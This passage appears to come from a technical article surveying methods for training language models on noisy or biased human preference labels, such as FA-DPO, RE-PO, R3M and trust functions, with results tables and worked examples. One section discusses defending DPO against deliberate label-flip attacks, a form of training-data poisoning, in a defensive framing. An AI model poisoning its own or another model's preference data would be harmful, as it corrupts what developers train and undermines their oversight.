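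This makes the model more cautious when people are divided, but it further shrinks rewards that random flips have already shrunk. With one vote per pair, q is 0 or 1, the range has no width, and the method is identical to DPO. Most preference datasets have one label per comparison, so developers would first have to collect more votes or estimate q with another model, whose errors would enter the training data.

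## What can be done when the mistakes follow a pattern?

Suppose every pair in a preference dataset contains a short answer and a long one, and the annotators always chose the long one. Two different worlds could have produced this dataset:

- In the first world, longer answers really are better, and the annotators are always right.
- In the second world, length has nothing to do with quality. The longer answer is better in only half of the pairs, but the annotators choose it every time, so half of the labels are wrong.

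The prompts, answers and labels are the same in both worlds, so training with any given loss produces the same model in both, apart from chance variation between runs. The better answer differs between the worlds in half of the pairs, and the model is wrong about each of those pairs in one world or the other. Its error rates in the two worlds therefore add up to at least 50%, so at least one of them is 25% or more. Changing the loss can move errors from one world to the other, but it can't bring the total below 50%.

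A model that predicts which answer an annotator would choose, called a human simulator, fits the data perfectly whether the annotator is right or wrong. Language models may be especially good at imitating people. The original weak-to-strong experiment tested several sets of labels that were equally accurate but had different errors. When the researchers flipped labels at random, the student models often kept improving throughout training. When they flipped the labels of the longest questions, the students learned the errors much faster than they learned a small model's mistakes.

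Developers need information from outside the comparisons to tell the two worlds apart. This information can be an assumption about how people make mistakes, some correct labels, or knowledge the model already has. The confidence loss relies on the model's knowledge.

### Predicting mistakes from the features of a pair

Some pairs may be harder to judge than others, for reasons that show in the text. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, propose FA-DPO (flipping-aware DPO), which trains two models together. One is the language model, which gives the label a probability p based on its margin, as in DPO. The other is a logistic regression that estimates ε, the chance that the annotator flipped this particular label. Its inputs are the average length of the two answers and the difference between their lengths, plus the same two quantities for their log-probabilities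 and their implicit rewards. The loss is

−log[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)].

This is forward correction with a separate error rate for each pair. At p = 0.5, the gradient weight is 0.4 if ε is 0.1, zero if ε is 0.5, and −0.4 if ε is 0.9. Training therefore reverses a label when the second model assigns it a high probability of being wrong.

To test the method, the researchers made up a random rule based on the same kinds of features and flipped the pairs that scored highest under it. They then gave FA-DPO only the length features, so it could not reproduce the rule exactly. The table shows the percentage of clean UltraFeedback test pairs that Pythia-1B, a small language model, ranked correctly.

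| Method | No added flips | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 68.2 | 58.6 | 51.9 |
| Conservative DPO | 67.2 | 59.0 | 53.9 |
| Robust DPO | 70.1 | 61.7 | 47.7 |
| ROPO | 70.8 | 58.9 | 54.1 |
| FA-DPO | 73.1 | 69.8 | 70.8 |

With 40% of the labels flipped, the other methods did little better than guessing, while FA-DPO lost only about two points. With Llama-3.1 8B at the same noise rate, FA-DPO reached 78.9% and DPO 65.0%. But the flips depended on the kinds of features that FA-DPO uses, and nobody knows how well those features predict real annotators' mistakes. Without added flips, FA-DPO ranked pairs more accurately than DPO, but its answers did not win more often.

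The theory also doesn't cover the start of training, when both the language model and the estimated flip rates are wrong. Xu and colleagues prove that the language model reaches the same solution as with clean data if the estimated flip rates are right, and that the estimated flip rates become right if the language model already predicts the true preferences. If 80% of labels favour an answer, a true preference of 80% with no flips fits the data exactly as well as 90% with 12.5% flips or 100% with 20% flips. Only the limited form of the flip model can favour one of these explanations.

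FA-DPO also can't represent an annotator who always prefers the longer answer. That annotator errs only when the shorter answer is better, but the regression uses only the size of the length difference, which is the same whichever answer is better. If the longer answer always wins in the dataset, FA-DPO can fit the data perfectly by rewarding length and estimating that nobody made a mistake.

### Estimating how reliable each annotator is

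RE-PO, the method with which Cao and colleagues scored the annotators of MultiPref, relies on knowing who gave each label. Every annotator has a reliability η, the chance that their label matches the true preference. Training alternates between two steps:

1. For each label, compute the probability that it is right, w = ηp / [ηp + (1 − η)(1 − p)], where p is the model's current probability for the label.
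2. Train the model on the given label with weight w and on the opposite label with weight 1 − w. Then move the annotator's reliability towards the average w of their labels.

If an annotator has a reliability of 0.9 and the model gives their label a probability of 0.2, w is 0.69, so the label still counts for more than its opposite. If the model gives the label a probability of 0.05, w falls to 0.32, and the opposite label counts for more.

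As long as η stays fixed, the gradient weight is w − p, the same as under forward-corrected DPO with an error rate of 1 − η. The method improves on forward correction because training estimates a separate error rate for each annotator, so developers don't have to supply one.

Cao and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true reliabilities if the model's probabilities already match people's true preferences. They acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could cause the method to treat wrong labels as reliable. The method works best when annotators make different mistakes, because a careless annotator's labels then conflict with what the model has learned from everyone else. If most annotators are biased toward long answers, the model learns the same bias. Careful annotators who sometimes choose the shorter answer then look unreliable, and the method gives their labels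 less weight.

Compared with ordinary DPO, RE-PO on MultiPref raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral-7B and from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama-3 8B. Another dataset did not record who gave each label, so the researchers treated all labels as coming from one annotator. Mistral's win rate rose from 28.5% to 35.5%, but much of this gain depended on the settings. With other starting values for the annotator's reliability or other update speeds, the win rate was between 30.1% and 33.4%.

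### Assuming that mistakes are rare

Annotators' mistakes may follow any pattern, even a malicious one, and still do limited harm if there are few of them. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, built a method called R3M on this assumption. Each pair gets its own offset δ, and the chance of its label becomes σ(margin + δ). A large offset explains away a label that the reward model can't account for, but every unit of offset costs a penalty λ. The best offset is

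δ = log(1/λ − 1) − margin,

or zero if this is negative.

With λ = 0.3, R3M gives a pair an offset only if its margin is below 0.85. The offset raises the margin to exactly 0.85, where the gradient weight is 0.3. R3M is therefore equivalent to the ordinary loss with the gradient weight capped at λ. At a margin of −4, the weight is 0.3 instead of 0.98. The cap limits the influence of any single label, but the loss is not redescending, because the weight of a contradicted label stays at 0.3 however negative the margin becomes.

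Bukharin and colleagues prove that the learned reward can be about as accurate as with clean data if the wrong labels do not outnumber the separate rewards to be learned. For a fixed set of prompts and answers, the number of rewards is fixed, so the share of wrong labels must shrink towards zero as the dataset grows. A constant error rate, such as the 15% found in HH-RLHF using Gemini, breaks this condition. The theorem also sets the penalty so high that increasing an offset always adds more to the loss than it removes. Every offset therefore stays at zero and R3M becomes ordinary reward training, so the theorem does not show that the offsets help.

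The experiments are better evidence that they do. Bukharin and colleagues trained Llama-2 7B on HH-RLHF and on human comparisons of summaries, and Claude 3 compared the trained models' responses with those of the model before preference training. Adding the offsets to DPO raised the win rate from 59.9% to 64.1% for dialogue and from 57.7% to 62.1% for summaries. In the dialogue data, 1.2% of the pairs received an offset, far fewer than the 15% that Gemini considered wrong.

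They also simulated a consistent error, in which a rater judges a robot's movements mainly by the last few moments. R3M did better than the standard loss for all three robots at all three strengths of this bias, but the gains were often small compared with the variation between runs. On a scale where 1 is the performance reached with the true reward, the largest gain was from 0.16 to 0.38 and the smallest was from 0.78 to 0.79.

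### Trimming against deliberate flips

An attacker who can flip a limited number of labels will choose the ones that do the most damage. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, limit this damage without trying to find the flipped labels. Under DPO, a label to which the model assigns probability p pushes the margin one way with weight 1 − p, and the opposite label would push it the other way with weight p. Flipping a label therefore changes the total push by exactly 1, whatever the model currently predicts.

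When an attacker flips the label on a pair of answers, the effect on the model depends on how different the answers are. For a log-linear model, which scores each answer by a weighted sum of fixed features, the flip changes the gradient by β times the distance between the answers' features. Developers can compute this amount before training, and it is the same whether or not the label has been flipped. They then drop the K pairs with the highest values, where K is an upper limit on the number of flips. Some of the remaining labels may still be flipped, but each of those flips has less influence.

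In the main experiment, Yang and colleagues flipped 30% of 160,000 comparisons and measured the KL divergence between the resulting model and one trained on clean labels. When they flipped the pairs with the most influence, trimming reduced the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018. This is the ideal case for the method, because it trimmed exactly the flipped pairs. They also simulated an attacker who steers training towards a particular model. Trimming combined with a penalty on large parameter changes gave a divergence of 0.118, compared with 0.130 for the penalty alone.

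Trimming discards the pairs whose answers differ most, and many of those have correct labels. When the researchers flipped less than 20% of the labels, losing this information could do more harm than the attack. The guarantee fails if K is too low. If annotators favour long answers in every kind of pair, the remaining data still contain that pattern.

### Learning when to trust a weak supervisor

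When the supervisor is a model, developers can look at its internal activity as well as its answers. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) used a dataset with correct labels to train a small network that reads the weak supervisor's last layer at the end of its answer and estimates the probability that the answer is correct. Developers then use the network to score the supervisor's labels on new questions, and train the student only on the highest-scoring ones.

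The table gives the students' accuracy in percent. Within each row, the three training sets were the same size.

| Task | Supervisor and student | Randomly chosen weak labels | Most trusted weak labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | OLMo2 1B and 13B | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | Qwen3 0.6B and 14B | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
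| Competition mathematics | Qwen3 1.7B and 8B | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Chess puzzles | OLMo2 1B and 13B | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
| Chess puzzles | Qwen3 0.6B and 14B | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

On the knowledge questions, the trusted labels were about as useful as correct ones. In chess, they ranged from much less useful than correct labels to more useful. The network tended to choose easier puzzles, but this does not explain why the Qwen student did better with trusted labels than with correct ones. When the researchers chose weak labels at random from puzzles of matching difficulty, the student's accuracy was only 35.9%. A small part of the explanation is that some of the supposedly wrong moves were good. A chess program often rated them above the official solutions, and replacing them with those solutions lowered the student's accuracy from 44.1% to 43.6%.

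This approach can filter out consistent errors as long as the weak model makes similar errors on the labelled data. In the experiments, a network trained on one set of multiple-choice questions worked well on others, but it became less reliable when the format changed, for example to chess. The approach also has no direct equivalent for human annotators, because developers can't read their internal activity. Uzunoğlu and colleagues leave noisy human labels to future work.

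Developers can also use the supervisor's labels only where the student needs them. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) trained a strong student model to predict the probability that it would answer a question correctly, using a separate dataset with known answers. If this probability was above 80%, they used the student's own answer as the label. Otherwise they used a mix of 90% the supervisor's label and 10% an average of other questions' labels, weighted toward similar questions.

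The confidence loss also reinforces the student's own answers, whether or not the student's confidence is justified. The table shows the percentage of the performance gap recovered when Qwen-1.8B supervised Qwen-14B.

| Method | Science | Reading comprehension | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 44.8 | 17.6 | 21.2 |
| Confidence loss | 59.4 | 32.9 | 20.9 |
| Reverse KL | 50.0 | 33.7 | 31.4 |
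| Selective training | 70.8 | 40.7 | 44.6 |

Selective training had an advantage here, because the other three methods did not use the additional correct answers. Its results also depended on the supervisor. When GPT-2 provided the labels, selective training recovered only 14.9% of the gap in reading comprehension, though the alternatives recovered less.

### What unlabelled data cannot show

Unlabelled questions are cheap, so developers might hope to use them to find out which supervisor is best for their student. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove that this is impossible in general. Let s be a student's prediction and f the true value. The student's average squared error is

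average of s² − 2 × average of s × f + average of f².

Unlabelled questions are enough to compute the first term. The last term is the same for every student, so it doesn't affect the comparison. But the middle term measures how well the predictions match the truth, so it can't be estimated from unlabelled questions alone, however many there are.

Li and Cai illustrate this with two worlds. Each question has three features, u, z and v, and each feature is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the others. The first supervisor's label is 2u + z + v and the second's is −2u + z − v. The student can use only u and z, so it learns 2u + z from the first supervisor and −2u + z from the second. The true value is ½u + v in world A and −½u − v in world B. All questions, labels and predictions are the same in both worlds, but the errors are not:

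| | Average squared error in world A | Average squared error in world B |
|---|---|---|
| First supervisor | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Its student | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Second supervisor | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Its student | 8.25 | 4.25 |

The first supervisor produces the better student in world A and the second in world B. Mixing their labels reduces the error, but the best weight for the first supervisor is 5/8 in world A and 3/8 in world B. Without correct labels, the safest choice is to weight both equally. This gives the student an error of 2.25 in either world, compared with 2 for the best mixture, and no other method can guarantee a smaller error.

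Looking for the student that improves most on its supervisor doesn't help either. In world A, the first student is better than the second, even though the first does worse than its own supervisor and the second's error is 3 lower than its supervisor's.

Comparing the supervisors with each other does not solve the problem either, because it shows how their errors differ but cannot reveal an error that they all share. Developers can learn more by assuming that the errors of three or more supervisors are unrelated in a particular way. Even then, one number remains unknown, and they cannot use unlabelled data to check whether the assumption is true.

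The proof covers squared loss and students whose predictions are a linear function of their training labels, such as a final layer fitted to fixed features. But a method that worked for every student without further assumptions would also have to work for these simple students. Li and Cai tested the theory only on simulated data and leave open how often accuracy is misleading in practice.

### How far a few correct labels go

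In the example with two worlds, the only missing information is the average of u × f, which is +0.5 in world A and −0.5 in world B. If a developer estimates this average from 100 correct labels and uses it to choose the mixture, the student's expected error is only 0.01 above the best possible. Li and Cai prove that with m supervisors and n correct labels, this excess error is at most proportional to (m − 1)/n. This bound does not depend on how many features the student has, so choosing between supervisors can take far fewer correct labels than training a student on them.

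The dataset in which annotators always chose the longer answer is even easier to resolve. If length is irrelevant, the chance that the longer answer is better in all ten of ten randomly chosen pairs is 1 in 1,024, so ten judgements from an accurate expert can nearly settle the matter. Weaker patterns require checking more pairs. Suppose the longer answer is better either 80% or 50% of the time. A developer who checks 30 pairs can conclude that the rate is 80% if the longer answer is better in at least 20 of them, and 50% otherwise. This rule will be wrong at most 5% of the time in either case.

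Such a check works only if the expert does not share the annotators' bias and the developer knows which pattern to look for. Thirty judgements on length may not help detect a bias towards flattery. A random sample of the whole dataset can also miss an error that affects a small group. If legal questions make up 1% of the data, a sample of 400 contains about four of them.

Correct labels can also be used to decide when to trust a weak supervisor. Uzunoğlu and colleagues use a small sample with correct labels to measure the error rate of the weak labels that score above a given threshold. They add a safety margin of √(log(1/δ)/(2n)), where n is the number of weak labels checked above the threshold and δ is the accepted risk that the true error rate exceeds the measured rate plus the margin. They then choose the lowest threshold that keeps this sum within a target. If 4% of the checked labels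 are wrong, the target is 10% and the accepted risk is 5%, n has to be about 420. In their test with a 10% target, the method kept 16% of the weak labels, with an error rate below the target. The margin is strictly valid only for one threshold fixed in advance, so comparing many thresholds weakens the guarantee.

A model that copies its supervisor's mistakes may still hold the information needed to correct them. In the original weak-to-strong experiments, researchers fine-tuned large models on weak labels and then fitted a new final layer on correct ones. Average accuracy was 78%, compared with 72% when they skipped the fine-tuning on weak labels and 82% when they trained the whole model on correct labels. Training on the weak labels, despite their errors, had made the right answers easier to read from the model's internal activity. The result does not show how few correct labels this repair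 needs.

### When the minority is not mistaken

If 60% of people prefer a brief answer, 40% prefer a detailed one and all of them label honestly, the data contain no errors. Several of the methods described above would still treat the 40% as wrong. The sigmoid loss pushes the predicted preference for the brief answer towards 100%. RE-PO assumes that each pair has one true preference, so if the same 40% of annotators choose the detailed answer every time, it can fit the data perfectly by giving them a reliability of zero and counting their votes in reverse.

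Researchers disagree about when a minority view counts as a mistake. FA-DPO assumes a common human intention, which outside influences such as distraction sometimes distort. Bukharin and colleagues list personal bias among the causes of incorrect labels. Treating a minority view as a mistake makes sense for a question about the safe dose of a drug, where 40% of annotators can be wrong, but much less sense for tone, level of detail or politics.

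One option is to keep soft labels, so that the reward model learns the 60% itself and not just which answer won. Cross-entropy does this if the model can pool similar pairs, and the margin is then 0.41. But the second stage of RLHF can undo this. If the reference model gives both answers equal probability and β is 0.1, the trained model gives the brief answer 98% of the time. It would keep the 60:40 split only if the penalty were ten times stronger, at β = 1.

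Soft labels also can't distinguish preferences from slips, but asking each person twice would. People with settled preferences would repeat their answers, while people who slip at random 40% of the time would give the same answer twice on only 52% of pairs. Asking twice doesn't detect a consistent bias, because a person who always mistakenly chooses the longer answer will do so again. Asking annotators to explain their labels and review the explanations later, as in the VariErr study, can expose some of these errors.

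Developers can also model the groups separately. Bukharin and colleagues mention earlier work that learns a mixture of reward models to represent diverse preferences. Suppose each person values their preferred answer at 1 and the other at 0. A chatbot that always gives the brief answer scores 1 with the 60% majority and 0 with the minority, for an average of 0.6. A chatbot that alternates between the two answers averages 0.5 with each group. If the chatbot knows which group a user belongs to, it can score 1 with everyone.

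To learn the groups, developers need several labels from each annotator and a record of who gave them, which many datasets lack. They also need a way to tell which group a new user belongs to. People who share a misconception also form a group, so a separate reward model for them would reward answers that repeat it. Developers still have to decide which differences are preferences and which are errors, and they can't do that from the comparisons alone.
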